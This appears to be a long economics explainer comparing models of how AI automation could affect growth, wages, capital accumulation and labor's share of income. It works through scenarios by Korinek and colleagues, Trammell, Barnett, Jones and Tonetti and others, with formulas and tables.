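The same formula gives a break-even elasticity of 0.96 for the extreme scenario, which can't be right, since the simulation shows the wage falling 9.2 percent at an elasticity of 1. The formula is a first-order approximation that treats all changes as small. It assumes that each 1 percent rise in the rental rate lowers the wage by two-thirds of a percent, because capital initially earns 40 percent of income and labor 60. By 2030 in the extreme scenario, capital earns more than half of income, so each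 further 1 percent rise lowers the wage by more than 1 percent. Solving the model's exact equations, without research and unemployment, gives a break-even elasticity of about 2.1 for the extreme scenario and 1.7 for the substantial one. The approximation is too optimistic about wages in both scenarios, but badly so only in the extreme one.

#### Which elasticity is realistic?

Workers gain when the elasticity of capital supply is 3, the baseline, and lose when it is somewhere around 2. Korinek and colleagues started from long-run work by the economists Benjamin Moll, Lukasz Rachel and Pascual Restrepo, in which households hold more wealth when it earns a higher return. That work implies an elasticity of about 6, which the three economists considered conservative because much of the evidence points to a less elastic supply. The figure applies to an economy that has had decades to adjust. Korinek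 and colleagues halved it but acknowledge that 3 is still higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply. They chose a high value because much of the new capital would be computing equipment, which companies can finance on world markets and build within a year or two.

The size of the capital buildup is a reason to doubt that 3 is low enough. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock ends 56.3 percent above the no-AI path. The model starts with capital worth about three and a half years of output, so the extra capital would be worth some $66 trillion, or nearly two years of the country's output without AI. The economy would have to build it in less than four years, on top of normal investment.

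People's expectations could make capital scarcer still. Someone who expects to be much richer in a few years has less reason to save today, and Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that this reduces the supply of savings and pushes up real interest rates. The model leaves out this effect because it has no Euler equation, which ties the return on saving to how fast people expect their consumption to grow. Korinek and colleagues say that adding one could raise the return to capital substantially. By the wage equation, that would leave workers with less of the gain. The model's baseline therefore probably overstates wages in the fastest scenario, although nobody has measured by how much.

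#### So-so automation

The break-even formula also implies that weaker AI can be worse for wages. The saving per task, a, is in the denominator, so a smaller saving raises the elasticity that workers need to break even. If AI in the substantial scenario cut the cost of a task by 20 percent instead of 36 percent, the break-even elasticity would be about 3.4 under the formula and about 4 under the exact equations. Both are above the baseline of 3, so the average wage would fall below the no-AI path.

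Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, distinguish two effects of automation. The displacement effect takes tasks away from workers, while the productivity effect makes the economy richer and raises demand for the tasks people still do. Displacement is just as large when a machine is barely cheaper than a worker as when it is far cheaper, but the productivity gain is much smaller. They therefore expect the worst results for labor where the displaced workers were cheap to employ and the technology is only slightly better. Acemoglu's usual example is the self-checkout till, where the customer does the cashier's work. In Robohub's *Study finds stronger links between automation and inequality*, he describes such "so-so technologies" as devices that cut a firm's costs a little without giving it a reason to hire more people or pay them more.

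Korinek and colleagues modeled a case of this kind. They took the reach, diffusion and savings from the substantial scenario and the automation share, lack of new tasks and difficulty of switching jobs from the extreme one, and set the capital supply elasticity to 1. In this case, GDP in 2030 is 7.2 percent higher than it would be without AI, but labor income is lower by 4.3 percent of no-AI GDP. Labor would have earned 60 percent of GDP without AI, so workers' total pay is about 7 percent lower.

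Every value in that case lies within the ranges that Korinek and colleagues consider across their scenarios and reruns, and growth is far from explosive. Falling pay requires automation that saves little and spreads widely while capital is scarce, not AI that outperforms people at everything. Forecasters who expect AI to disappoint as a technology therefore can't conclude from that alone that pay won't fall.

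### Lower pay or fewer jobs

When demand for cognitive workers falls, firms can cut their pay, employ fewer of them, or both. The scenarios so far assume that each year the cognitive wage closes half the gap to the level that would keep everyone employed, and that firms lay off the workers they don't want at the current wage.

The evidence on this speed is mixed. Employers rarely cut the pay of people who keep their jobs, which suggests that only about a tenth of the gap would close each year. But people who change jobs accept whatever the market offers, and displaced workers often earn 10 to 20 percent less when they find work again. Korinek and colleagues assumed that half the gap closes each year, because wages tend to fall when a shock is large and permanent. They then reran the extreme scenario at other speeds.

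| Share of the wage gap left after a year | Cognitive wage | Other wages | Average wage | Cognitive unemployment | GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fully flexible) | −42.2% | +70.1% | +1.6% | 2.6% | +36.6% |
| 50% (baseline) | −11.5% | +33.6% | +9.7% | 17.9% | +32.4% |
| 75% | −2.9% | +25.8% | +11.1% | 21.7% | +30.5% |
| 90% | +2.8% | +21.1% | +11.9% | 24.0% | +29.2% |

The average wage looks better when wages are rigid, but only because it leaves out people who have lost their jobs. Total labor income, which is the average wage times the number of people employed, hardly depends on rigidity. It is about 2 percent above the no-AI path with flexible wages, 0.5 percent above in the baseline, and about 1 percent below when wages are most rigid. Rigidity mostly affects whether the loss comes as low pay for many people or unemployment for some.

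The flexible case comes close to a forecast of impoverishment. Nearly all cognitive workers, who make up about six in ten workers, keep their jobs, but their pay ends up roughly 39 percent below its mid-2026 level. GDP is more than a third above the no-AI path, and the average wage is slightly above it. An economist who looked only at GDP, unemployment and average pay would miss this pay cut. Whether these workers' households would be poorer also depends on their assets and government transfers, which the model does not track.

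### What the model leaves out

Korinek and colleagues list their omissions openly. The omissions push in different directions, so it isn't enough to say that the results are uncertain.

AI affects only cognitive tasks in the model, and the scenarios stop at 2030 largely because rapid progress in robotics would change the results after that. Capable robots would raise output further, but they would also compete with electricians, cooks and drivers, whose 33.6 percent pay rise in the extreme scenario depends on machines being unable to do their work. The rise in the average wage would also be at risk, since it comes entirely from those occupations.

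Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* that the model calculates GDP from supply alone, regardless of whether anyone can afford to buy the output. Mass layoffs would normally cut consumer spending and cause more layoffs, and a recession of that kind would make the extreme scenario worse for both output and workers. Building data centers has the opposite effect because it adds to demand now. The model leaves this out too, and several economists who reviewed a draft asked Anthropic to say so more clearly.

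The model doesn't include a government response. Transfers could in principle compensate the workers who lose out, but the model doesn't cover how they would come about. Politics could also prevent a scenario from happening, for example through opposition to data centers or demands to pause AI development, which Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* mentions.

**Research feedback.** In the model, AI speeds up research only by enlarging the economy, because research receives a set share of GDP. New ideas also get harder to find. In the extreme scenario, AI's boost to research adds just 0.6 percent to the stock of ideas by 2030, although the same increase in research would eventually add about 10 percent. The model leaves out any effect of better research on AI itself. Korinek and colleagues call their estimate of the research effect a likely lower bound, and more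 than one reviewer said they may be underestimating it.

The missing feedback matters most for the comparison with explosive growth. Anthropic says the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself. But the model takes that improvement as given, representing its effects as an assumed rise in the saving per task from 0.45 in mid-2026 to 0.80 in 2030. It can therefore show what such progress would do to the economy, but not whether the economy would produce it.

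Even with that progress built in, growth in the extreme scenario is about half the 30 percent threshold for explosive growth. The 15.4 percent figure is a change in logarithms over the final twelve months, equal to 16.6 percent in ordinary terms. The model's equations also rule out growth that accelerates without limit. An analyst can use the model to test whether falling pay is compatible with very fast growth, but not to settle whether it is compatible with 30 percent growth.

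Economists disagree over whether even the extreme scenario is possible. Some reviewers told Anthropic that it is better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest scenario understates what the data already show. In Nolan's account, Moll, who reviewed the draft and whose work on capital supply the model uses, lists five conditions for a growth explosion. Automation must spread faster than it ever has, people must keep buying what AI makes cheap, demand must absorb the extra output, there must be no major cyber incident that destroys trust, and AI must start to improve itself. The extreme scenario assumes the rapid spread and the self-improvement, takes for granted that demand will absorb the extra output, and leaves out cyber incidents. Its low elasticity of substitution between tasks allows for people spending a smaller share of their money on what AI makes cheap.

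Moll has also bet against growth this fast. According to Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he and Andrew Ho agreed in August to put up $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill and two others. MacAskill's side wins if US output per person grows at least 15 percent in a single year by the end of 2033. Growth in the final year of the extreme scenario would narrowly meet that threshold. At those stakes, MacAskill's side profits on average if the chance of such a year is above 20 percent.

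## Working out what full automation does to growth and wages

In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, people still do about 70 percent of the work without AI in 2030, so the supply of workers limits output. Growth of 30 percent a year is much easier to explain in the long-run case where machines can do every task, including building more machines. The strongest arguments for a collapse in wages also come from this case.

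### Why output can grow as fast as capital

Once machines can run themselves, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's case for explosive growth, the thousandth machine adds as much as the first. Trammell and Korinek write output in this case as

Y = A × K + B × L

where K is the capital stock, L is the number of workers, and A and B are what one unit of capital and one worker add to output in a year. They interpret A as the number of machines that a machine can build in a year. Firms can keep adding capital while the number of workers stays roughly fixed, so A × K eventually makes up almost all of output, and output grows as fast as capital:

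growth rate = saving rate × A − depreciation rate

Suppose $100 of machines produce $50 of output a year, and $10 worth of them wear out. If people save and invest 56 percent of output, they buy $28 of new machines. They end the year with $118 of machines, so capital and output have grown 18 percent. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) uses these values, which is why it forecasts 18 percent growth.

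The result depends on saving as much as on AI. If people saved 20 percent of output, they would only replace worn-out machines, and a fully automated economy would not grow. Households in Korinek and Suh's model save 56 percent because capital earns 40 percent a year after depreciation. For these households to produce 30 percent growth, $100 of machines would have to make about $74 of output a year.

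If productivity, A, rises too, growth accelerates. In Trammell and Korinek's illustration, robots double in number in one year and triple in the next. The elasticity of substitution between machines and people only has to be above one, so the machines can be imperfect replacements.

### The cost of a machine limits the wage

No firm will pay a person more than it would pay to rent a machine that does the same work. If such a machine costs $200,000 and earns 50 percent a year, as in the example above, it rents for $100,000 a year, and that is the most the worker can earn. If the machine's price falls to $40,000 and the return stays the same, the limit falls to $20,000. National output doesn't appear in this calculation, so the wage can stay flat while the economy doubles every few years.

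Restrepo (2025) works out the general case in *We Won't be Missed*. In the long run, people earn at most the value of the computing power needed to reproduce their most compute-intensive work. People who still do tasks that firms haven't automated earn less than this limit, because firms would automate those tasks if the workers cost more. Total pay therefore has a ceiling, and the labor share falls toward zero as computing power grows.

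Restrepo also concludes that the average wage ends up higher than before AGI. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, are less sure. They read his result as comparing no automation with full automation, and say workers could still lose in moving from today's partly automated economy to a fully automated one.

A limit on wages need not be low. Trammell (2025) argues in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* that a kilowatt-hour of electricity able to do a person's job would be worth a lot, so power companies would charge a lot for it. This is his answer to the common question of why anyone would hire a person if a robot could do the job for the price of a kilowatt-hour. He also compares robots to immigrants. If a country's population doubles and its stock of tools and buildings doubles too, wages stay the same.

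Wages fall in Trammell's example when robots are cheap to make compared with the equipment that people use. If equipment earns a third of income, his formula implies that cutting the capital needed per robot to an eighth would halve the wage and quadruple the return on capital. The higher return makes capital accumulate faster, so cheaper robots both speed up growth and lower wages.

General technological progress helps workers because it also improves their equipment. In Trammell and Korinek's version, with the same one-third share, wages fall only if robots improve more than three times as fast as general productivity. AI software probably improves that fast, since the computation needed for many AI capabilities has roughly halved each year, but physical robots may not.

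Full automation could also happen because wages have risen. If robots are expensive, firms buy them only once workers cost even more. Growth then accelerates sharply while wages level off near a historic high, as long as robots don't become cheap afterward.

### The race between automation and capital

Korinek and Suh study how an economy gets to full automation. They divide work into small tasks and rank them by complexity, measured by the computing power a machine needs to do them. Walking over uneven ground is easy for people but ranks high, well above adding up a column of numbers. Machines can do every task below a certain complexity, and this threshold rises as computing power grows. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5.

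Each newly automated task has the productivity and displacement effects that Acemoglu and Restrepo describe, and displacement gets stronger as workers crowd into fewer tasks. If machines can do so many tasks that the remaining ones can't occupy every worker, some workers must do the same tasks as machines, and the wage drops to what a unit of capital earns. With the 4.6 units of capital per worker that Korinek and Suh start from, this happens once machines can do 82 percent of tasks.

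The table applies their formulas to their starting values. If capital is fixed, nobody adds machines, and if it adjusts fully, investors immediately add machines until the return falls back to its normal level. The actual wage lies between the wages in these two cases, as long as households plan their saving sensibly.

| Tasks machines can do | Output, capital fixed | Wage, capital fixed | Wage, capital fully adjusted | Capital per worker after adjustment |
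|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61% (start) | 2.14 | 1.40 | 1.50 | 5.1 |
| 70% | 2.54 | 1.17 | 2.20 | 9.3 |
| 80% | 2.79 | 0.62 | 4.16 | 21.8 |
| 90% | 2.80 | 0.50 | 13.7 | 89.1 |
| 100% | 2.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | no limit |

When machines can do 90 percent of tasks, the wage could be about a third of its starting level or almost ten times that level, depending on how much capital people have built. At 100 percent, the wage is 0.50 in both cases, because there are no tasks left that only people can do.

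Whether machines ever automate all work depends on whether there is a limit to how complex human work can be. Korinek and Suh's bounded case assumes that the human brain has finite computing capacity, so some task is the hardest that people can do. Once machines can do that task, wages collapse however much people save. In the unbounded case there is always harder work left, and the result depends on the speed of automation.

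With their parameter values, wages grow 2 percent a year if the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by 1 percent a year. Wage growth peaks at 18 percent when that share shrinks by 9 percent a year. If it shrinks by 12 percent, wages grow 12 percent while output grows 18 percent. If it shrinks by more than 18 percent, automation outpaces saving and wages collapse. An economy growing 18 percent a year can therefore have wages that keep pace with output, lag behind it or collapse. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), workers' income similarly survives the approach to full automation if AI makes them productive enough or capital accumulates fast enough.

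Korinek and Suh simulated four paths:

| Scenario | Automation | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of remaining tasks each year | Grows about 2% a year | Rise almost as fast as output |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Growth reaches 18% a year | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Takes off earlier | Collapse after about 3 years |
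| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, with a long tail of hard ones | Grows throughout | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

In the last scenario, wages recover because people eventually build enough capital to make workers scarce again. A forecaster who looked only at the first few years would mistake the temporary collapse in wages for a permanent one.

The parameter values imply that the wage in the baseline scenario falls 64 percent, from 1.40 to 0.50, rather than the 85 percent Cunningham gave. The 85 percent figure matches a separate illustration in the paper, which assumes a fixed stock of ten units of capital per worker.

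Neither figure is a good guide to what people would earn. Korinek and Suh assume that one unit of labor and one unit of capital do an automated task equally well. Economists can't observe the relative productivity of labor and capital in tasks that machines don't yet do, and other values fit today's data just as well but lead to different final wages. Trammell made this criticism and confirmed it with Korinek, and their joint review repeats it. Capital accumulation stops raising wages once machines can do everything, but the model can't determine the level at which wages settle.

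Korinek and Suh also asked what would happen if a government slowed automation to maximize wage growth. In the baseline AGI scenario, the government would step in around year 14, and wages would keep growing exponentially. Output would eventually be almost 100 percent below what the economy could have produced.

#### Is the labor share already too high for workers' own good?

By Korinek and Suh's formulas, with capital fixed, the wage peaks when machines can do 58 percent of tasks, and their model economy starts just past that point. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, place rich countries well before the peak. They prove that in a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, where doubling every input doubles output, the labor share that maximizes the wage depends only on the amount of capital per worker. If the actual share is above that level, automation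 that lowers the share raises the average wage.

They estimate that the labor share is too high in all twelve industrialized countries they studied. They attribute about 16 percent of real wage growth in the United States between 1954 and 2019 to the fall in the labor share. At average US values, a 1 percent fall in the share raises the wage by 2.4 percent.

These estimates are weaker than the theorem because they depend on the unit in which Autor and Kausik measure capital. The main term in their formula multiplies the labor share by the logarithm of capital per hour worked. That logarithm is large if they count capital in dollars but negative if they count it in thousands of dollars, even though the economy is the same. The calculation also covers only small changes from the present, so it can't predict what happens near full automation.

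### Can the average wage fall?

Caselli and Manning (2017), in *Robot Arithmetic*, prove that under certain conditions new technology must raise the average wage. If the economy makes one good, workers receive whatever is left after the owners of capital have been paid:

w × L = Y − (interest rate + depreciation rate) × K

Better technology raises output. Firms buy capital until another unit adds only as much output as it costs, so paying for extra capital takes nothing from workers. If the interest rate stays the same, the wage must therefore rise. With many goods and many kinds of worker, the average wage still rises unless investment goods become more expensive relative to consumer goods, and in most data they are getting cheaper. At least one group of workers must gain, and all workers gain if they can switch occupations freely.

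The economist Herbert Simon reached the central result in 1965, as Digitopoly's *an old result on automation and wages* (2019) recounts. Suppose producing $100 of goods takes two hours of work and uses up $50 of capital, and the interest rate is 8 percent. Capital costs $54 with interest, which leaves $46 for labor, or $23 an hour. A new method takes one hour of work and $60 of capital. Capital now costs $64.80, which leaves $35.20 for the single hour of work. The method halves the labor needed, but the worker gets the whole gain because competition prevents firms from keeping it and the price of capital hasn't changed.

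Barnett reaches the opposite conclusion by adding land as an input. If AGI can do any job, deploying it is like adding workers to the economy. Even if firms add capital at the same pace, every worker, human or artificial, has less land and other scarce resources to work with, so each one adds less output and wages fall. Before the Industrial Revolution, the same process kept most people near subsistence. Wages could not stay below that level for long, because people starved and the workforce shrank. This limit doesn't apply to AGI, whose numbers can keep growing until wages fall to the cost of powering a machine, which may be less than the cost of feeding a person.

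A common reply is that people would keep a comparative advantage, so they would still have some work to do because machines would be put to better use elsewhere. Barnett accepts this, but he points out that comparative advantage guarantees only that people do better by trading with machines than by not trading with them. Their wages could still be too low to buy enough food.

Caselli and Manning's theorem and Barnett's argument are compatible because they make different assumptions. The theorem requires labor to be the only fixed input, meaning the only one people cannot increase. Barnett assumes that AGI makes labor expandable while land stays fixed. Caselli and Manning say that the gains could go to the owners of some other scarce input, such as a rare earth needed to make robots, and that their steady-state comparison doesn't suit an economy with robots identical to people.

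Trammell sorts the possibilities by how closely machines substitute for people and by whether doubling labor and capital doubles output. The table shows the effect on wages when capital is plentiful and all of one kind, and no other technology improves.

| If labor and capital both double, output | Machines are close but imperfect substitutes | Machines are perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Less than doubles, because land is scarce | Unclear | Wages fall |
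| Doubles | Wages rise | Unclear |
| More than doubles, because a bigger economy can specialize more | Wages rise | Wages rise |

### Testing the premises

Land and other natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income, according to Trammell and Korinek, and that share is not rising appreciably. If it stayed at 5 percent, multiplying labor and capital by ten would lower the wage by only 11 percent. Halving the wage would take a millionfold increase in both, or about 53 years of growth at 30 percent a year. At that growth rate, technology improving by 1.3 percent a year would cancel the fall in wages. On these numbers, scarce land alone would not push wages below subsistence within Barnett's twenty years.

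The share might not stay at 5 percent. If land and energy are strong complements to everything else, their share stays small while they are plentiful and rises toward 100 percent once they run short. Trammell and Korinek think such a hard limit is far off because people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. But explosive growth would bring the limit much closer. If energy use grew 30 percent a year, it would match that sunlight in about 32 years. Thompson and colleagues note that growth without limit requires AI to replace scarce materials, space and energy as well as labor.

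A small fixed factor can still matter a great deal over time. Korinek and Suh reran their business-as-usual scenario with a fixed factor earning 10 percent of income. Wages peaked after about ten years and fell to the return on capital by year 25, even though people never ran out of tasks. Growth also ended, because the scenario held the rest of technology constant. Trammell and Korinek let technology keep improving and find that, with a land share of 5 percent, full automation raises long-run growth more than tenfold. If technology improved by 1.5 percent a year, the economy would grow by 30 percent a year. Wages would stay flat despite this growth if the improvement helped people and machines equally.

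Barnett expects technological progress to protect wages for a while, but his case that they will eventually fall below subsistence depends on that progress ending. He calculates that productivity growth of 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. That is a good reason to think growth must end eventually, but it is little evidence about whether growth will end within a hundred years, and he puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence in that time at two in three.

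His twenty-year forecast instead relies on copies of AGI multiplying as fast as chip factories can turn out hardware, while railroads and other infrastructure take far longer to build. Workers would then share too little physical capital. Barnett calls this argument imprecise, since AGI could also speed up construction and research. The near-term risk he describes comes mainly from slow capital accumulation, which also determined the results for 2030, and much less from land.

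Caselli and Manning compare economies that have stopped growing, and say it isn't clear to them why new technology would raise the interest rate. Explosive growth would raise it by weakening the motive to save, as Chow and colleagues argue. If households save as they do in Korinek and Suh's model, the interest rate is 8 percent when the economy grows 2 percent a year and 40 percent when it grows 18 percent. In the example based on Simon's argument, a 40 percent rate raises the cost of capital under the new method to $84 and leaves the worker $16 an hour, less than the original $23. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a fall in wages in the economy that growth forecasters describe.

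Moll made a related point in a comment on Digitopoly's post, saying that the result does not hold in his work with Rachel and Restrepo on capital supply. According to slides from the Bank of England's *The Labour Market Impact*, when capital is scarce, new technology hurts workers because investment is too low rather than too high.

The theorem holds even if firms charge more than their costs, as long as the markup stays constant. If AI lets a few firms raise their markups, those firms can keep the gain and real wages can fall, even with plenty of capital and land. Autor and Kausik's theorem has the same weakness, and they say that if market power reduces labor's share, wages would fall.

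Trammell thinks economists often overlook that capital can move between uses. If robots become very productive, investors will put money into robots instead of the tools, vehicles and offices that make people productive. In his example, tools earn a third of the income in the sector that employs people, and wages halve when robots become four times as productive. Wages rise only if the technology used by people improves more than half as fast as the robots do. This effect doesn't depend on land, and output can still grow explosively.

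Barnett commented on Trammell's post that they had set out almost the same conditions for falling wages, and that he considered those conditions fairly plausible. Trammell replied that he might be the more pessimistic of the two, because capital could also move away from the uses that help workers.

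## Finding the bottleneck and who is paid for it

Under full automation, tasks that only people can do no longer limit output. Until then, firms can speed up some tasks enormously while others stay slow, and the slow tasks limit what the economy can produce. Whatever the slow tasks depend on becomes scarce and expensive, so whoever supplies it can earn a growing share of national income.

### What happens when half the tasks become free

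Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call tasks "weak links" when they are complements, so that plenty of one can't make up for a shortage of another. They ask how much output would rise if machines could do one group of tasks in unlimited quantities at no cost. If that group earns a share s of national income today, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, the answer is

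new output ÷ old output = [1 / (1 − s)]^(σ / (1 − σ))

The formula follows from the kind of production function that Korinek and colleagues use. When σ is below one, each task enters the sum with a negative exponent, so a task's term falls to zero as its quantity grows without limit. The terms for the other tasks remain, and they made up 1 − s of the original sum.

If the free tasks account for half of income and the elasticity is 0.5, output doubles and then stops rising, as Amdahl's law implies. With the same share and an elasticity of 0.3, which Jones and Tonetti prefer, output rises by only 35 percent. The table uses their formula to show output in other cases as a multiple of its starting level.

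| Share of income earned by the tasks that become free | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 33% (half of all pay, a rough figure for cognitive work) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

At an elasticity of one or more, output has no limit, even if only the software tasks become free.

The formula holds the other tasks fixed, so it leaves out what displaced workers do next. If people did all the work at first and everyone from the automated half moved to the other half, output would be twice what the formula gives, or 4 times its starting level with an elasticity of 0.5 and 2.7 times with 0.3. The gain would still have a limit.

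The history of computing is the main everyday evidence for an elasticity below one. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones's observation that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Yet US income per person kept growing at about 2 percent a year, as it has since 1870. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds that computers still earn less than 5 percent of US value added because their prices fell so fast. This history shows that cheap computing has limited value by itself. But those computers couldn't take over most other tasks, so their history gives little evidence about how long the remaining tasks will need people.

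### The cost disease

The economist William Baumol observed in 1967 that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy, while slow-improving services grow. Economists call this the cost disease. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, combine it with automation. In their model, people do the tasks that machines can't yet do, and the division of income depends on two forces:

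capital income ÷ labor income = [β / (1 − β)]^(1/σ) × (K/L)^(−(1 − σ)/σ)

Here β is the share of tasks that firms have automated and K/L is capital per worker. Automating more tasks raises capital's income relative to labor's, but increasing capital per worker lowers it, because machine-made goods become so cheap that people spend a smaller share of their money on them.

With an elasticity of 0.5, raising the automated share of tasks from 80 to 90 percent multiplies capital's income relative to labor's by about five. Capital per worker would have to rise about fivefold to offset this increase.

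Aghion and colleagues simulate an economy that automates a constant fraction of its remaining tasks each year. Growth settles at a steady rate, and capital's share of income levels off at about one-third. Workers keep the rest even as their share of tasks shrinks toward zero, because the work they still do is essential and expensive. This result requires enough investment. If automation runs too far ahead of saving, capital's share rises to 100 percent, as in Korinek and Suh's model.

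Aghion and colleagues say that economists don't know enough about how automation happens to predict which force will be stronger. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes a case in which firms gather data as they use machines, and the data makes the machines more productive. Automation then spreads quickly enough to outweigh the cost disease, even when tasks are complementary, and capital's share of income rises at labor's expense. So weak links limit growth, but they don't guarantee that workers keep their share of income.

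### Jones and Tonetti's two paths

Jones and Tonetti estimate how fast the weak links have been disappearing. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list about 150 essential tasks in each industry and to judge how far firms had automated each one at different dates. They combined the answers with official data on output, capital and labor, and conclude that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, the US private business sector would have lost 87 percent of its productivity growth up to 2023.

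They call the measurement "heroic", and the results are sensitive to it. If the true pace of automation were half what ChatGPT reported, the machines' advantage in private business would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. With an elasticity of 0.1 instead of 0.3, the lost productivity growth would fall from 87 to 57 percent.

Jones and Tonetti then simulate a future in which automation and research speed each other up. In the first path, machines keep improving at the pace of the private business sector. Growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would be at a constant growth rate. In the second path, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, with an advantage of 9.5 points a year. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Unless some tasks always need people, income becomes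 infinite before 2060, which in practice means that growth has become explosive.

These numbers are still changing. The March draft had the fast path at 9.6 percent in 2040. Jones's slides from May 2026 show it reaching 13 percent, which Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) also dates to 2040. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the gap between economists and AI developers to their views on bottlenecks.

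Bayesian Investor accepts the model but disputes the calibration, and expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. Jones and Tonetti think people may still be rewiring old buildings and running kindergarten classes decades from now. Bayesian Investor expects general-purpose robots to match people at about the end of this decade, and argues that the elasticity will then stop mattering because human labor will no longer be the weak link. The evidence for that date is mostly AI's rapid progress on cognitive tasks, which may not carry over to physical ones. The claim about elasticity also goes too far, because Bayesian Investor expects energy to limit growth after 2030. If energy is hard to replace, the elasticity still determines how much it limits output.

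### The feedback from automated research

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues reach a much more dramatic conclusion in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. If AI can do a fifth of workers' tasks in every sector, including research, the extra output pays for more AI workers, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's argument. Some of them do research on chips and algorithms, so each unit of computing power supports more and better AI. Others improve technology in the rest of the economy.

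Growth explodes if these loops together give increasing returns, meaning that each dollar spent on running AI ultimately produces more than a dollar of output. In Davidson and colleagues' model, whether this happens depends on the labor share, how quickly research in each field runs into diminishing returns, and the share of tasks automated in each sector. Using estimates from earlier studies, they find that automating 13 percent of workers' tasks in every sector is enough to make growth explode, and automating 8 percent doubles the long-run growth rate. Automating a task in chip research counts several times as much as automating one in goods production, because chip research has historically met much weaker diminishing returns than other research.

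A simpler economy shows how much the research on AI itself contributes. Aghion and colleagues give the condition for an economy with a single kind of research:

η × b / [(1 − a) × (1 − φ)] > 1

Here a is the capital share in producing goods, b is the share of research tasks that machines do, and η is the percentage by which output rises when the stock of ideas grows by 1 percent. φ is negative when new ideas get harder to find. With η at 1, φ at −2 (Jones and Tonetti's value), and an initial capital share of 40 percent, growth explodes only if AI automates more than about 64 percent of workers' tasks, assuming the same fraction in production and in research. Davidson and colleagues' threshold is far lower because in their model research also improves the AI workers and the chips they run on.

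Davidson and colleagues say that just above the threshold, growth could take many decades to become extreme. In one illustrative calculation, fully automating software research and a small part of the rest of the economy leads to infinite output within six years, but the calculation leaves out bottlenecks. Korinek, one of the four economists, did this work at the University of Virginia and now leads research on transformative AI at the Anthropic Institute.

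### The assumption that divides them

Davidson and colleagues set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at one, and Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.3. With an elasticity of one, firms spend a constant share of their budgets on a task however cheap it gets, so every doubling of the number of AI workers raises output by the same percentage. With an elasticity below one, that share shrinks as AI work becomes plentiful, and each doubling raises output by a smaller percentage than the one before.

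The difference is very large at the 13 percent threshold. If workers earn 60 percent of income, 13 percent of their tasks account for about 8 percent of income. By Jones and Tonetti's formula, making all of that work free would raise output by about 3.5 percent, before displaced workers moved to other tasks. With an elasticity of one, the same amount of automation is enough for explosive growth.

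Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption rules out bottlenecks, which they consider important, but reply that growth can still explode if AI keeps taking over new tasks quickly enough. Growth does explode in Jones and Tonetti's model once the last weak links are gone, which supports that reply. Jones and Tonetti also calculate a measure of increasing returns that must exceed 1 for growth to explode when people's share of tasks shrinks toward zero. The measure is 0.95 when machines improve at the historical pace and 2.06 when they improve at the pace of the computer industry.

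The two papers' conclusions are therefore closer than their headline numbers. Both allow explosive growth, but with an elasticity below one, such growth requires automation to continue until people have almost nothing left to do. Computing has long been cheap while growth has stayed modest, which favors an elasticity below one. A forecaster who cites the 13 percent figure should treat it as a threshold for an economy without bottlenecks and explain why the remaining 87 percent of tasks won't hold growth back.

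### When people are the bottleneck

If only people can do the scarce tasks, wages rise. Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but Jones points out that there are now more radiologists and they earn more. Reading scans is only part of their job, so faster reading makes the rest of their work more valuable. Jones expects the opposite for Uber drivers, because a self-driving car takes over their whole job.

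Workers can gain even if AI doesn't make them more productive. Rinehart (2024), in *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, explains that employers in sectors where productivity grows slowly have to raise pay to compete with sectors where it grows faster. A nursery can't look after ten times as many children per worker, but it must pay enough to stop its staff from leaving for better jobs. Pay rises this way only if there are better jobs to leave for. If AI eliminates office jobs, former office workers may apply to the nursery, and pay there could fall.

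Whether people remain the bottleneck depends on the tasks that are hardest to automate. Restrepo separates bottleneck work, without which growth can't continue, from supplementary work, which the economy can grow without. He expects firms to automate all bottleneck work as computing power grows, possibly leaving some supplementary work to people. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds physical bottlenecks to his model. If computing power has a ceiling, people can keep physical work because automating it costs too much. If computing power grows without limit, people are sure to keep such work only if at least one essential physical task can't be automated at any price. Many physical tasks are hard to automate today, but it is much harder to identify one that machines will never be able to do.

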